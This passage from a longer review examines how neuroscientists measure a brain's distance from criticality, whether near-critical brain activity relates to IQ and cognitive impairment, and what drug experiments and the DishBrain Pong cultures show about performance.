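| 0.9 | 0.037 | 270 |
| 0.98 | 0.0073 | 1,380 |
| 0.99 | 0.0036 | 2,770 |
| 0.999 | 0.00036 | 27,700 |

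In this simple case φ plays the same role as the branching ratio, and halving its distance from 1 roughly halves d₂. With more weights, there are more critical models, and one of them may be closer. Values of d₂ are therefore comparable only if the fits use the same number of weights and the same time step.

Sooter and colleagues tested d₂ on simulated data with known distances from criticality. It worked well on spike-like data, a nonlinear process and a network of 1,000 spiking neurons. It tended to overestimate the distance for very bursty activity, which an autoregressive model fits badly.

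They then used d₂ to compare sleep and waking, on which earlier studies had disagreed. The data came from the visual cortex of eight rats, recorded for 96 to 240 hours each, and from 13 mouse recordings of about six hours. They counted spikes in bins of 40 milliseconds. In both species, the cortex was closest to criticality when the animals were awake and farthest from it in non-REM sleep. Avalanche sizes and durations also followed power laws over the widest range during waking. Some earlier avalanche studies may have missed the difference because avalanche analysis ignores the quiet periods between bursts.

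d₂ also works on short recordings, which makes it much more practical than avalanche statistics for following a brain over time. Calculated from 60-second windows, it distinguished waking, REM sleep and non-REM sleep with 94% accuracy in mice and 74% in rats. It also predicted changes in muscle activity within each state. However, the full set of history weights predicted the animals' state better than d₂ did, so waking and sleep also differ in ways that distance from criticality does not capture.

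Long decay times often accompany small values of d₂, but signals with the same longest timescale can differ more than tenfold in d₂. Filtering can also affect d₂ by removing the slow fluctuations on which it depends. Sooter and colleagues therefore advise caution in comparing spikes with other signals, such as local field potentials, which researchers usually filter. Recording fewer neurons probably makes d₂ smaller, because it adds noise, and noise makes any two models harder to tell apart.

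A more basic limitation is that d₂ describes a signal, not its cause. A slowly drifting hidden input could also make the history weights sum to almost 1, so even a very small d₂ does not rule out such an input.

### Fisher information

Du, Liardi and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality*, object that d₂ depends on how well the chosen type of model fits the data. They also object to the usual branching-ratio estimates, which assume that activity spreads without the long-range correlations typical of criticality. Their alternative is Fisher information, which measures how much a system's behaviour changes when a parameter θ changes slightly:

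G(θ) = average of (d ln p(x | θ) / dθ)²

Here p(x | θ) is the probability of observing activity x when the parameter is θ. A system is most sensitive to its control parameter near the critical point, so G should peak there. Du and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of a branching process, a network of 1,000 spiking neurons, and a whole human brain wired according to scans of nerve fibres.

In a real brain the control parameter is unknown, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the observed branching ratio, σ, which is the activity at one moment divided by the activity at the moment before. In both neural models, the network spent the least time near σ = 1 at its critical point, although many researchers would expect σ to stay close to 1 there. Activity fluctuates most strongly at the critical point, so it is usually growing or shrinking. In the branching process, the time near σ = 1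 changed in only one direction as m increased. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of handling simulated avalanches that never end. Counting how often σ is near 1 is therefore a bad way to look for criticality.

The Fisher information of σ was more useful. To calculate it, the researchers grouped moments with similar values of σ and measured how quickly the distribution of activity changed from one group to the next. The result peaked at σ = 1 whether or not the network was critical, but the peak was tallest and narrowest near the critical point and became lower and wider farther away.

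In the spiking network, the peak could be used to measure distance from criticality only on the subcritical side. Above the critical point, it hardly changed, probably because inhibition limited activity, so it did not indicate how supercritical the network was. The peak's height also grew with network size, so networks of different sizes could have peaks of different heights at the same distance from criticality.

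Du and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations, and it needs long, detailed recordings of a network in a steady state. Researchers don't have to choose a dynamical model, but they still have to choose bin widths and, for some signals, a threshold for activity. d₂ is currently the better-supported measure for recordings from living animals.

### False scaling from the wrong time bin

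Another approach, called phenomenological renormalization, is to coarse-grain the neurons themselves. Researchers find the patterns in which neurons tend to fire together, then keep the strongest half of these patterns, then the strongest quarter, and so on. If the neurons are independent, the distribution of the remaining activity approaches a bell curve. Researchers take a distribution that keeps a different shape as a sign of criticality.

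*The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha, 2026) tested this method on two simulated networks of 10,000 neurons with known critical points, using 256 neurons from each. The method requires dividing time into bins and marking each neuron as active or silent in each bin. In one of the networks, no fixed bin width worked on both sides of the critical point. Bins of 25 milliseconds made subcritical activity look critical because almost every bin was empty, while bins of 120 milliseconds made supercritical activity look critical because almost every bin was full.

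The solution was to make the bin width proportional to the average time between a neuron's spikes. The signs of criticality then appeared only close to the true critical point. To check the bins, Nascimento and colleagues also recommend shuffling the intervals between each neuron's spikes, which destroys the correlations between neurons, and rejecting the bins if the shuffled data still look critical.

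Even with suitable bins, different versions of the method can give conflicting results. *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (Cambrainha, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared areas of the mouse visual cortex and hippocampus. The team used fixed bins of 50 milliseconds, but compared the results with shuffled data. The areas that receive visual information first were closest to criticality according to measures based on the size of fluctuations and the frequency of silence, but farthest from it according to a measure based on how long activity lasted. If two measures rank brain areas in opposite orders, "closer to criticality" has no clear meaning until researchers specify the measure.

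### Several distances in one network

A single brain area can also contain subnetworks at different distances from criticality, as Stefens and colleagues found in the visual cortex of mice. They recorded thousands of neurons using a microscope with a wide field of view. Avalanches often overlapped, so they used a mathematical method to separate the combined activity into patterns that recurred across neurons and time. The avalanches linked to arousal spread the farthest, were the closest to critical, and had the best dynamic range.

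The team also argues that a narrow field of view misses overlapping avalanches and makes the cortex look subcritical. The multistep correction may not solve this problem, because it assumes that the recorded neurons represent the whole network. However, the number of subnetworks and their boundaries may depend on the method used to separate them, so researchers should try other methods on the same data.

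A single estimate of distance from criticality can miss large differences within a network. Suppose two independent subnetworks receive equally strong random input, one with m = 0.9 and the other with m = 0.99. In the memory model from the previous section, the variance of each is proportional to 1/(1 − m²), so the second produces about 90% of the variance in their combined activity. An overall estimate would mostly reflect the second subnetwork and would barely change if the first moved much farther from criticality.

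### Measuring hardware

Measures of distance from criticality are easier to check in hardware than in brains, because engineers can often change the control parameter themselves. They can raise the voltage across a nanowire network or strengthen the connections on a chip, then see whether the measure changes as it should. On a digital chip they can also record every artificial neuron, which removes the bias from recording only some of them.

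| Measure | What the device would need | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio | Separate events to count, and a natural time step | Electrodes on a nanowire network record currents, not the switching of each junction |
| Decay time | One signal under constant input | Slow drift in the device lengthens the estimate |
| DFA exponent | A long signal with slow fluctuations | It does not show the side of the critical point |
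| Functional excitation/inhibition ratio | Rhythms whose strength varies, and a new model to calibrate the ratio | Many devices have no counterpart to excitation and inhibition |
| Spin-glass susceptibility | Simultaneous signals from many points | Shared electrical noise looks like criticality |
| d₂ | One unfiltered signal, with the same time step for every device | Sudden switching may make the signal too bursty |
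| Fisher information | A known control parameter, and long recordings at many settings | The device may change during the measurements |
| Phenomenological renormalization | Signals from hundreds of units | The right time bin changes with the level of activity |

The decay time and d₂ are the easiest to transfer to hardware, since each needs only one signal. Fisher information could work better in hardware than in brains, because engineers could calculate it for the real control parameter instead of the observed branching ratio. This is harder in nanowire networks than in digital chips because nanowire junctions change resistance with use, so sweeping the voltage up and then down could give two different critical points.

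For any of these measures, engineers would need to hold the input constant or use the same input for every device, so that differences between readings come from the devices. They should also express decay time in multiples of the time a signal takes to pass from one unit to the next, because a chip that runs a thousand times faster than a brain would have a decay time a thousand times shorter even with the same branching ratio.

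## Do people whose brains are closer to critical score higher on tests?

Hengen has said that he would be proved wrong if children with higher IQs turned out to be farther from criticality. The results so far mostly favour him. In several studies, people whose brain activity looked closer to critical did slightly better on reasoning tests. But researchers have used very different measures, and other differences between people could explain some of the relation.

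### Brain scans of adults

The best-known result comes from Ezaki and colleagues, who calculated spin-glass susceptibility, χ, from the resting brain scans of 138 adults aged 18 to 85. The volunteers had taken a standard IQ test that measures performance IQ, which mainly reflects fluid intelligence, and verbal IQ, which reflects knowledge of words.

After adjusting for age and sex, Ezaki and colleagues found that χ had a correlation of 0.24 with performance IQ, 0.19 with the combined score, and 0.06 with verbal IQ. The verbal correlation was not statistically significant. They also tested the gap between the performance and verbal correlations, and it was larger than chance would easily produce. Excluding two outliers raised the correlations to 0.27 for performance IQ and 0.13 for verbal IQ, so the gap is less sharp than in the main results.

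Two further checks support the result. A similar quantity for a different transition, to the phase in which nearly all regions take the same state, had no significant correlation with IQ. The DFA exponent, which reflects long-range temporal correlations, had a correlation of 0.29 with performance IQ when averaged across brain regions. The two measures together accounted for 11% of the differences in performance IQ.

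None of the volunteers was very close to the critical point. In the fitted model, the links between regions would have had to vary about 45% more in strength to reach it. A high χ therefore meant only that a person was closer to it than other people.

Criticality may also have little to do with the correlation. χ is essentially the sum of the squared covariances between brain regions, and earlier studies had linked how strongly regions covary to intelligence. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the scans with random data that had the same covariances, they got similar results. They also think a simple statistical model fitted to the same covariances would probably predict IQ better than χ, although prediction was not their aim.

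### What a correlation of 0.24 means in practice

The square of a correlation, r, is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Here it is 0.24², or about 6%. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone who knows nothing about a person and guesses 100 will typically be off by 15 points. With a reading that has a correlation of r with IQ, the typical error becomes

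error = 15 × √(1 − r²)

which is 14.6 points when r is 0.24. The same correlation can also be expressed as the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher reading has the higher IQ. If both quantities follow a bell curve, this chance is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

The table includes a range for χ because a correlation from about 130 people is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.24 runs from about 0.07 to 0.40. For comparison, the last row is for a short, four-part IQ test. *Critical Dynamics in the Association Cortex Predict Higher Intelligence* (Cristian, Kooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that this test has a correlation of at least 0.82 with the full test.

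| Information about a person | r | Variation explained | Typical error | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 15.0 points | 50% |
| χ, low end of the range | 0.07 | 0.5% | 15.0 points | 52% |
| χ, best estimate | 0.24 | 6% | 14.6 points | 58% |
| χ, high end of the range | 0.40 | 16% | 13.7 points | 63% |
| Short IQ test | 0.82 | 67% | 8.6 points | 81% |

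Someone whose χ is one standard deviation above average has an expected IQ of 103.6, but a 95% chance of being anywhere between 75 and 132. An employer or a school would learn far more about a person's IQ from a few minutes of puzzles than from an 11-minute brain scan.

The true relation could be stronger than 0.24, because errors in either measurement weaken a correlation. The observed value equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people. If repeated scans had a reliability of 0.5 and the IQ test one of 0.92, the true correlation would be

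0.24 / √(0.5 × 0.92) = 0.35

Even that would account for only about an eighth of the variation in IQ. It would also matter more for theory than for assessing individuals, because the observed correlation still limits how well a single scan can predict a person's IQ.

### Larger samples from one dataset

*Avalanche criticality in individuals, fluid intelligence, and working memory* (Xu, Feng and Yu, 2022) studied 295 adults aged 22 to 36 from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans and test scores. The researchers calculated the average synchrony and the entropy of synchrony for 96 brain regions during a 14-minute scan. Entropy was highest at moderate synchrony. Wu and colleagues later found the same inverted U in a larger sample.

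Xu and colleagues found some evidence that the top of this curve was a critical point. They compared three groups of 20 people, with low, moderate and high synchrony. The groups' branching ratios were 0.72, 1.01 and 1.20, respectively, and a ratio of 1 is expected at criticality. The moderate group also came closest to satisfying the exponent relation for avalanches.

People with higher entropy tended to do better on a test of reasoning with shapes and on a working-memory test that involved sorting lists of foods and animals by size. Entropy was not related to vocabulary. Ezaki and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure and different people, which makes it less likely that either result was due to chance.

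The effects were even smaller, however. A curve that peaked at moderate synchrony accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in reasoning scores and 2.3% of that in working memory scores. The p-value for reasoning was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, explaining 1.5% of the variation reduces the typical error in predicting a person's score from 15 points to 14.9. The narrow age range and the different reasoning test may have contributed to the weaker result. Publication bias may also have made the earlier estimate too high.

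Xu and colleagues then calculated the entropy separately within each of 246 regions. It correlated with reasoning scores mainly in frontal and parietal areas, which many earlier studies had linked to intelligence. This makes the result more biologically plausible, but it does not show that criticality is the relevant property of these areas. Healthy people differ considerably in how strongly their brain areas synchronise, and *Brain criticality predicts individual levels of inter areal synchronization* notes that earlier studies had linked these differences to cognitive performance. Synchrony might therefore correlate with test scores for reasons unrelated to criticality.

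Another study of the same project asked whether genes influence both criticality and test scores. Xin, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic contributions to brain criticality and its relationship with human cognitive functions*, analysed scans from 250 identical twins, 142 fraternal twins and 437 unrelated people. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version of the method, heritability is

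2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlations for some trait were 0.6 and 0.4, for example, genes would account for about 40% of the differences between people.

*New Study Reveals Genetic Link Between Brain Criticality and Human Cognition* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) reports that genes had a significant influence on criticality and that some of the same genetic influences affected cognitive performance. The Academy's summary does not give the size of either effect. Even a large genetic overlap would not show that criticality improves thinking, because the same genes could affect brain activity and test scores through separate routes. Genes also influenced criticality more strongly in the primary sensory areas than in the association cortex, which combines information from several senses and supports planning and reasoning. If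 inherited differences in criticality were an important cause of differences in intelligence, one might expect the reverse.

The study by Xu and colleagues, the twin study, and the study by Wu and colleagues all use data from the Human Connectome Project, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### EEG recordings of children

Cristian and colleagues came closest to testing Hengen's prediction. They recorded five minutes of EEG from 128 participants aged 6 to 19, who rested with their eyes open. They calculated each participant's functional excitation/inhibition ratio in the alpha rhythm, which is below 1 for a subcritical network and above 1 for a supercritical one. They estimated IQ with a short four-part test.

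Children with higher IQs had higher ratios in the association cortex. The standardised slope, which can be read much like a correlation, was 0.24 after adjusting for age and sex. In areas that process sensation and movement, it was 0.07 and not statistically significant. The whole sample averaged 0.87, on the subcritical side. In the association cortex, the 22 children with the highest IQs averaged 0.98, about four-fifths of a standard deviation higher than the 17 children with the lowest IQs. This difference seems more impressive than a slope of 0.24 only because the comparison leaves out the middle 70% of the children.

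The slope only partly tests whether children whose brains are closer to critical have higher IQs. A rising straight line predicts a higher IQ at a ratio of 1.3 than at a ratio of 1, but the setpoint view and the theory behind the measure both imply that 1.3 should be worse. Most of the children had ratios below 1, so for them a higher ratio did mean being closer to critical. But with an average of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.19, roughly a quarter of the ratios would be above 1. A better test would relate IQ to how far each child's ratio was from 1.

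The contrast between brain areas is also less certain than it looks. A slope can be significant in one area and not in another even if the two slopes hardly differ. Cristian and colleagues tested the difference directly and got a p-value of 0.04. But their model used eight readings from each child and did not allow the difference between areas to vary from child to child for reasons unrelated to IQ, which tends to make the p-value too small.

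The gap between children with high and low IQs was clearest in adolescence, mainly in the association cortex. This area develops later than sensory areas, so criticality may matter more once it has matured. But the researchers tested each child only once, so they could not tell whether children who moved closer to a ratio of 1 also improved on tests. The age difference also limits the use of the ratio, because the same reading would mean different things at 8 and at 16.

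Another complication is that 16% of the readings did not pass the DFA threshold of 0.6 and were treated as missing. Cristian and colleagues replaced them with values predicted from the rest of the data, which can strengthen relations that the prediction method has already picked up. When they repeated the analysis without the predicted values, the relation between the ratio and IQ still varied with age and brain area. The result also held when they adjusted the frequency band to each child, which matters because the alpha rhythm is slower in some younger children.

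The researchers also measured how steeply the strength of the EEG signal, excluding its rhythms, falls as frequency rises. Children with higher IQs had a shallower slope in the association cortex, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more excitation. But there is no agreed critical value for this slope, so it cannot show whether those children were closer to a critical point or past it.

In adults, criticality was related to reasoning but not to vocabulary. The study could not check for this pattern because its short IQ test combined verbal and nonverbal problems.

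### Contrary results

In a smaller study, being closer to critical went with lower intelligence in young adults. Jiang, Qiao and Li (2021), in *Distance-based functional criticality in the human brain*, scanned 31 adults aged 19 to 33 and 28 aged 36 to 64. They used an index based on the theory of tipping points. When a group of brain areas approaches a sudden change, its activity should fluctuate more, its members should become more strongly correlated with one another, and their correlations with the rest of the brain should weaken. For each point on the cortex, the index is therefore

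(size of fluctuations × correlation with nearby points) / correlation with distant points

A higher value means that a sudden transition is more likely. In the young adults, people with higher IQs had lower values in the left occipital-temporal sulcus, an area on the underside of the brain. In the middle-aged group, people with higher IQs had higher values in a different area, the right insula, although one figure caption describes this relation as negative. Jiang and colleagues suggest that young adults need fewer large changes in brain activity to perform well, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

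This is weak evidence against the setpoint view. With 31 people, a correlation must be at least 0.36 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for the thousands of cortical points the researchers searched. A study of this size can therefore detect a correlation as weak as 0.24 only when chance exaggerates it. Jiang and colleagues also analysed the data with 16 combinations of settings and reported the most pronounced results, although they say the settings made little difference. The volunteers had an average IQ of 123, so the study provides little evidence about people of average ability.

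Results from other measures and tasks are also mixed. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant*, a review, describes a study in which people whose fluctuations in response speed had longer-lasting effects made fewer errors on a task and scored higher on executive function (planning and self-control). But *Critical dynamics predicts cognitive performance and provides a common framework* (Müller, Miron and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Irrmischer and colleagues in which strong long-range correlations in fast brain rhythms were associated with poor sustained attention. It also cites a study by Haque and colleagues that found criticality was greatest in people with moderate ADHD symptoms. These results fit better with the view that the best operating point depends on the task than with the view that being closer to critical is always better.

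Each of these studies used a different combination of measure, test and age group, so none directly replicates another. A replication would need about 135 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24, and about 540 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.12, which would explain about as much of the variation in scores as Xu and colleagues found for reasoning. The researchers would also have to fix the measure, settings and statistical test in advance, because each offers many choices that could make a weak relation look statistically significant. Cristian and colleagues entered their study in a public trials registry, but registration prevents such selective choices only if it specifies the analysis.

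### Other explanations

Some volunteers doze in the scanner, and people who are often short of sleep may also do worse on IQ tests, so tiredness could account for part of the correlation. The main analysis by Ezaki and colleagues adjusted only for age and sex, and Xu and colleagues also checked for education, but neither adjustment would remove the effect of sleepiness. A better study would monitor volunteers' eyes or brain rhythms during the scan and compare people at the same level of alertness.

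Age is a particular concern in a sample aged 18 to 85. IQ scores already take age into account, and Ezaki and colleagues also removed a straight-line age trend from χ, but that adjustment is not enough if χ changes little until middle age and then changes quickly. Xu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by studying adults under 37.

Head movement alters the correlations between brain regions and could bias the result in either direction. Suppose people with lower scores move more. If movement makes distant regions look more strongly correlated, it raises χ in those people and hides part of a true relation. If it mainly adds unrelated noise to each region, it lowers χ and can create a relation where none exists. Xu and colleagues used scans already cleaned with 24 signals derived from head movement, but some effects of movement may remain. They also kept the average signal of the whole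 brain, which breathing and drowsiness can affect. Ezaki and colleagues removed this signal in their main analysis and got nearly the same correlation, 0.22, when they kept it.

Random noise in a recording lowers χ and the DFA exponent, which makes a brain look farther from critical, but it moves the functional excitation/inhibition ratio towards 1. If the children with lower IQs had fidgeted more and produced noisier recordings, their ratios should have been closer to 1 than those of the other children. Cristian and colleagues found that they were farther from 1, so noise alone probably does not explain their result, though it could still explain the results from scans.

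### Whether the measures agree

The few available comparisons suggest that people who are close to critical by one measure are often not close by another, which makes it harder to believe that there is a single underlying distance from criticality. The statistics for the combined analysis in Ezaki and colleagues' study imply a correlation of about 0.26 between χ and the DFA exponent. Cristian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between their two measures in the association cortex. In each case, one measure accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other.

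Some disagreement is natural, because the measures concern different critical points:

| Study | People | Transition or sign of criticality | Relation to test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezaki and colleagues | 138 adults | Random switching to frozen disorder (spin glass) | 0.24 with performance IQ, 0.06 with verbal IQ |
| Xu and colleagues | 295 young adults | Unsynchronised to synchronised activity | About 1.5% of reasoning and 2.3% of working memory |
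| Cristian and colleagues | 128 children | Too much inhibition to too much excitation | Slope of 0.24 in association cortex, 0.07 in sensorimotor cortex |
| Jiang and colleagues | 59 adults | Warning signs of any sudden change | Negative in young adults, positive in middle age |

Ezaki and colleagues link the spin-glass boundary to the edge of chaos, while Xu and colleagues interpret their own results as evidence for the avalanche transition but say a brain could be near both. Researchers could calculate all these measures from the same recordings and check whether each one predicts test scores after accounting for the others. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the weak correlations with IQ reflect one property of the brain or several. *Scale specific dynamics of high amplitude bursts in EEG* reports that avalanches were scale-invariant both at rest and during two tasks, but that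 their details differed from person to person. It notes that it is unclear how criticality would account for differences in thinking between people and between tasks.

### Detecting impairment in people with epilepsy

Müller and colleagues looked for impairment instead of ranking healthy people. They analysed recordings from 104 people with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls to prepare for possible surgery. The 81 patients in Berlin had also taken 14 tests of language, attention, working memory and verbal memory. The researchers counted a patient as impaired in one of these areas if at least two results were a standard deviation or more below the norm. By this standard, 54 patients had impaired language and 17 had impaired attention.

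Müller and colleagues measured how long fluctuations lasted in the strength of very fast activity, at 56 to 96 cycles per second, which closely follows the firing of nearby neurons. The skull filters out most of this activity, so ordinary EEG cannot replace electrodes inside the skull. For each electrode, they calculated how long the correlation between the activity's strength at one moment and its strength later took to fall by half. In their simulation of 1,024 neurons, the correlations lasted longest near the critical point and were shorter on both sides.

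Patients with impairments tended to have shorter correlations. Müller and colleagues made 102 comparisons across different abilities, parts of the brain and days in hospital. Of these, 20 were statistically significant, when about five would be expected by chance, and 11 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. After the same correction, neither the strength of ordinary brain rhythms nor the presence of a visible brain lesion predicted impairment. The 102 comparisons used the same patients repeatedly, so they are not independent. "Predicted" here means only that the groups differed on average, since the study did not test how well the measure could identify impairment in new patients.

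Another weakness was that patients had taken the tests an average of 6.8 months before the recordings, and their medication or illness could have changed in between. Such changes probably made the relation harder to detect. The results were strongest on the first day in hospital, before doctors had adjusted most patients' drugs and repeated seizures could affect the recordings.

Müller and colleagues also examined three things that can impair thinking in people with epilepsy: slow waves like those of deep sleep, brief epileptic discharges between seizures, and antiseizure drugs. Each shortened the correlations in the Berlin group and in a second group of 23 patients in Freiburg.

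| Comparison | Berlin | Freiburg |
|---|---|---|
| Without slow waves → with them | 0.53 → 0.45 s | 1.0 → 0.8 s |
| Without discharges → 5 to 30 per minute | 0.6 → 0.5 s | 1.0 → 0.8 s |
| Lowest drug dose → highest | 0.53 → 0.48 s | 1.2 → 0.9 s |

These comparisons are fairly convincing because each patient served as their own control. The effects of drugs and slow waves also agree with an earlier study of full-day recordings, *Spatial and temporal correlations in human cortex are inherently linked*. But the correlations lasted about twice as long in Freiburg as in Berlin, a larger difference than any of the three factors produced. The reason is unclear because the two hospitals had different patients and recording schedules. A fixed threshold for impairment that worked in one hospital might fail in the other.

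Müller and colleagues conclude that drugs, discharges and slow waves all impair thinking by moving the brain away from criticality, but the evidence for the link to impaired thinking is incomplete. Drug dose and the frequency of discharges did not predict which patients were impaired, and slow waves did so in only one comparison. The researchers suggest that dose may not have predicted impairment because all the patients had treatment-resistant epilepsy. To show that these factors impair thinking through criticality, they would have needed to test the patients repeatedly and see whether scores fell when the correlations became shorter.

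Longer correlations are not always better. After the researchers accounted for discharges, correlations in the Berlin patients tended to be slightly longer in the areas where seizures began. A drug that shortens correlations may impair thinking somewhat while preventing seizures. Müller and colleagues warn that moving a patient closer to criticality could make seizures more likely.

A measure that detects impairment well may still be nearly useless for ranking healthy people, because illness and drugs can push a brain much farther from its usual state than healthy brains normally differ from one another. Suppose a measure correlates at 0.5 with test scores in a mixed group of patients and healthy people, and the healthy people vary only a third as much on it as the whole group does. If the same straight line relates the measure to scores in patients and healthy people, with the same scatter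 around it, the correlation among healthy people alone is about 0.19.

Comparing patients with their own earlier readings would avoid many of these problems, because a patient's age, schooling and skull stay much the same from week to week. Doctors already reduce antiseizure drugs under supervision before surgery, which lengthens the correlations within days. Giving patients short tests throughout this time would show whether their thinking improves as the correlations lengthen, if researchers account for practice on the tests and the effects of any seizures.

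## Does moving a network towards criticality improve its performance?

Brain scans and EEG recordings suggest that people with near-critical brains score slightly higher on tests, but these measurements cannot show that criticality causes the higher scores. To find out, researchers have to change a network's distance from the critical point and see whether its performance changes. They have done this by applying drugs to living tissue and by adjusting connection strengths in software.

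### Drugs in cultured cortex

Kinouchi and Copelli's model predicted that a network's dynamic range should be widest at the critical point. In *Neuronal Avalanches Imply Maximum Dynamic Range in Cortical Networks at Criticality*, Shew, Yang and colleagues (2009) tested this on slices of rat cortex grown on a grid of electrodes. They recorded each culture's spontaneous activity for an hour, then gave it electric shocks of different strengths, each 40 times, and measured the response over the next half second. They repeated the measurements after adding drugs that weakened either excitation (AP5, with or without DNQX) or inhibition (picrotoxin).

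To judge how far a culture was from criticality, they compared the sizes of its spontaneous bursts with the −3/2 power law expected at the critical point:

κ = 1 + average of (F_critical − F_measured)

F is the share of bursts smaller than a given size, and the average covers ten sizes. Too many small bursts push κ below 1, which suggests a subcritical network, and too many large ones push it above 1. In the researchers' simulations, κ rose almost linearly with the branching ratio.

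| Condition | κ | Dynamic range | Strongest stimulus in range ÷ weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation weakened | 0.81 | 3.4 dB | 2.2 |
| No drug | 1.14 | 5.0 dB | 3.2 |
| Inhibition weakened | 1.51 | 2.4 dB | 1.7 |

As the theory predicted, cultures with weakened excitation hardly responded to weak shocks, and those with weakened inhibition responded almost as strongly to moderate shocks as to the strongest ones. The differences in range were much smaller than in Kinouchi and Copelli's model, where the critical network's range was nine times as wide as that of unconnected units. One reason is that the researchers kept shocks to 200 microamperes or less to avoid damaging the tissue, so some cultures never reached their maximum response. Experimental noise also narrows the measured range.

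The experiment might show only that cultures work best without drugs, since any drug that disrupts healthy tissue could impair it. Two results count against this explanation. The two types of drug narrowed the dynamic range in opposite ways, one by making weak stimuli harder to detect and the other by making strong stimuli harder to tell apart. A drug's effect also depended on the culture's κ before treatment, as expected if distance from criticality matters. A stronger experiment would test whether weakening excitation widens the dynamic range of naturally supercritical cultures.

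Shew, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Information capacity and transmission are maximized in balanced cortical networks*, used the same drugs to study information. They recorded which electrodes were active in each burst and calculated the entropy of these patterns. The entropy and the mutual information between the strength of a shock and the pattern that followed it were both highest when κ was close to 1.

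Entropy peaks because stronger excitation has two opposing effects. It brings more sites into each burst, which at first raises entropy. For example, if a culture had 16 recording sites that acted independently, the patterns would have an entropy of 4.6 bits when each site had a 5% chance of joining a burst, and 13 bits when the chance was 25%. But stronger excitation also makes the sites act together, which lowers entropy. If all 16 always switched on and off together, there would be only two patterns and at most 1 bit of entropy. Shew and colleagues found that entropy peaked when the average site joined about a quarter of the bursts.

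They also predicted from the cultures that activity in living animals with κ between 1.0 and 1.1 would have an entropy of 5.7 bits, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The measured entropy was 7.5 bits in awake monkeys and 7.1 bits in anaesthetised rats, which did not differ significantly from the prediction. In the whisker experiment by Gautam and colleagues, the state with the widest dynamic range also had a κ of about 1.

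These experiments are good evidence that the balance of excitation and inhibition affects how well cortical tissue represents a stimulus, and that the best balance is close to the one that produces critical-looking avalanches. However, responses to identical shocks varied most near that point, which would be a disadvantage in tasks that need reliable responses. The cultures also had no task to do, so although a wide dynamic range helps a network register its input, the experiments do not show that the network can use that input.

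### Cultured neurons playing Pong

Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023), in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, studied DishBrain, a system in which cultured neurons on an electrode array play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Each array held about a million neurons, which came from mouse embryos or human stem cells. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture at places that depended on the ball's position relative to the paddle. The researchers assigned other areas of the culture to control the paddle, and its direction depended on which of these areas were more active. The culture received a predictable stimulus after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss.

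In rest sessions, the neurons' activity still moved the paddle, but the neurons received no information about the ball. The culture could therefore hit the ball only by luck, so these sessions gave the researchers a baseline.

The main comparison covered 192 game sessions and 116 rest sessions from 14 cultures. The researchers used three measures of criticality:

- the branching ratio, m, estimated with Wilting and Priesemann's multistep method;
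- the gap between the predicted and measured values in the exponent relation, which should be close to 0;
- an error that shows how poorly avalanches of different durations fit a single shape after rescaling, which should also be close to 0.

Cultures were closer to criticality during the game than at rest by all three measures. They also hit the ball more often. Shuffling the timing of activity in the game sessions raised the average exponent gap from 0.30 to 0.63, so the result depended on the order of events and not just on the amount of activity.

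The branching ratios can't be compared directly with those from the animal recordings described earlier, because the researchers used time steps of 50 milliseconds instead of 4. In a second set of sessions, m averaged 0.914 at rest, which corresponds to a decay time of about 560 milliseconds. In 4-millisecond steps, that would be m = 0.993, closer to 1 than the median of 0.984 in living rats, cats and monkeys. By this measure, the resting cultures were subcritical but not unusually far from the critical point, although their exponent gap was very large.

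The game also gave the cultures changing input, which usually makes m look too high. The rise in m during the game could therefore partly reflect the stimulation rather than stronger spreading within the culture. An experiment could check this by blocking a culture's connections with a drug and then stimulating it with the signals from an earlier game.

### Criticality and hits

Across sessions, cultures closer to criticality tended to hit the ball more often, but the relation was weak. The ratio of hits to misses correlated with the branching ratio (0.24), the exponent gap (−0.13) and the shape error (−0.17). The strongest correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance. The researchers describe the correlations as exploratory and did not correct them for multiple tests.

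They also calculated these correlations across all sessions, including rest. Game sessions had both more hits and activity closer to criticality, so combining them with rest sessions would create a correlation even if criticality made no difference during play. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the averages and standard errors in the second set of sessions. With the same mix of game and rest sessions as in the main comparison, it would produce correlations of about 0.08 for the branching ratio (about a third of the observed correlation), −0.12 for the exponent gap (nearly all of it) and −0.12 for the shape error (most of it). A correlation among game sessions alone would be much better evidence that criticality helps a culture play.

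Comparing different types of feedback was more informative. In the "silent" condition, the researchers replaced the stimuli after hits and misses with a pause in all stimulation. In the "no-feedback" condition, the ball bounced back even if the paddle missed it, so the culture still received information about the ball but a miss had no consequences.

| Condition | Branching ratio | Exponent gap | Shape error | Hits per miss |
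|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.914 | 2.01 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Stimulus after hits and misses | 0.956 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Silent | 0.970 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| No feedback | 0.960 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

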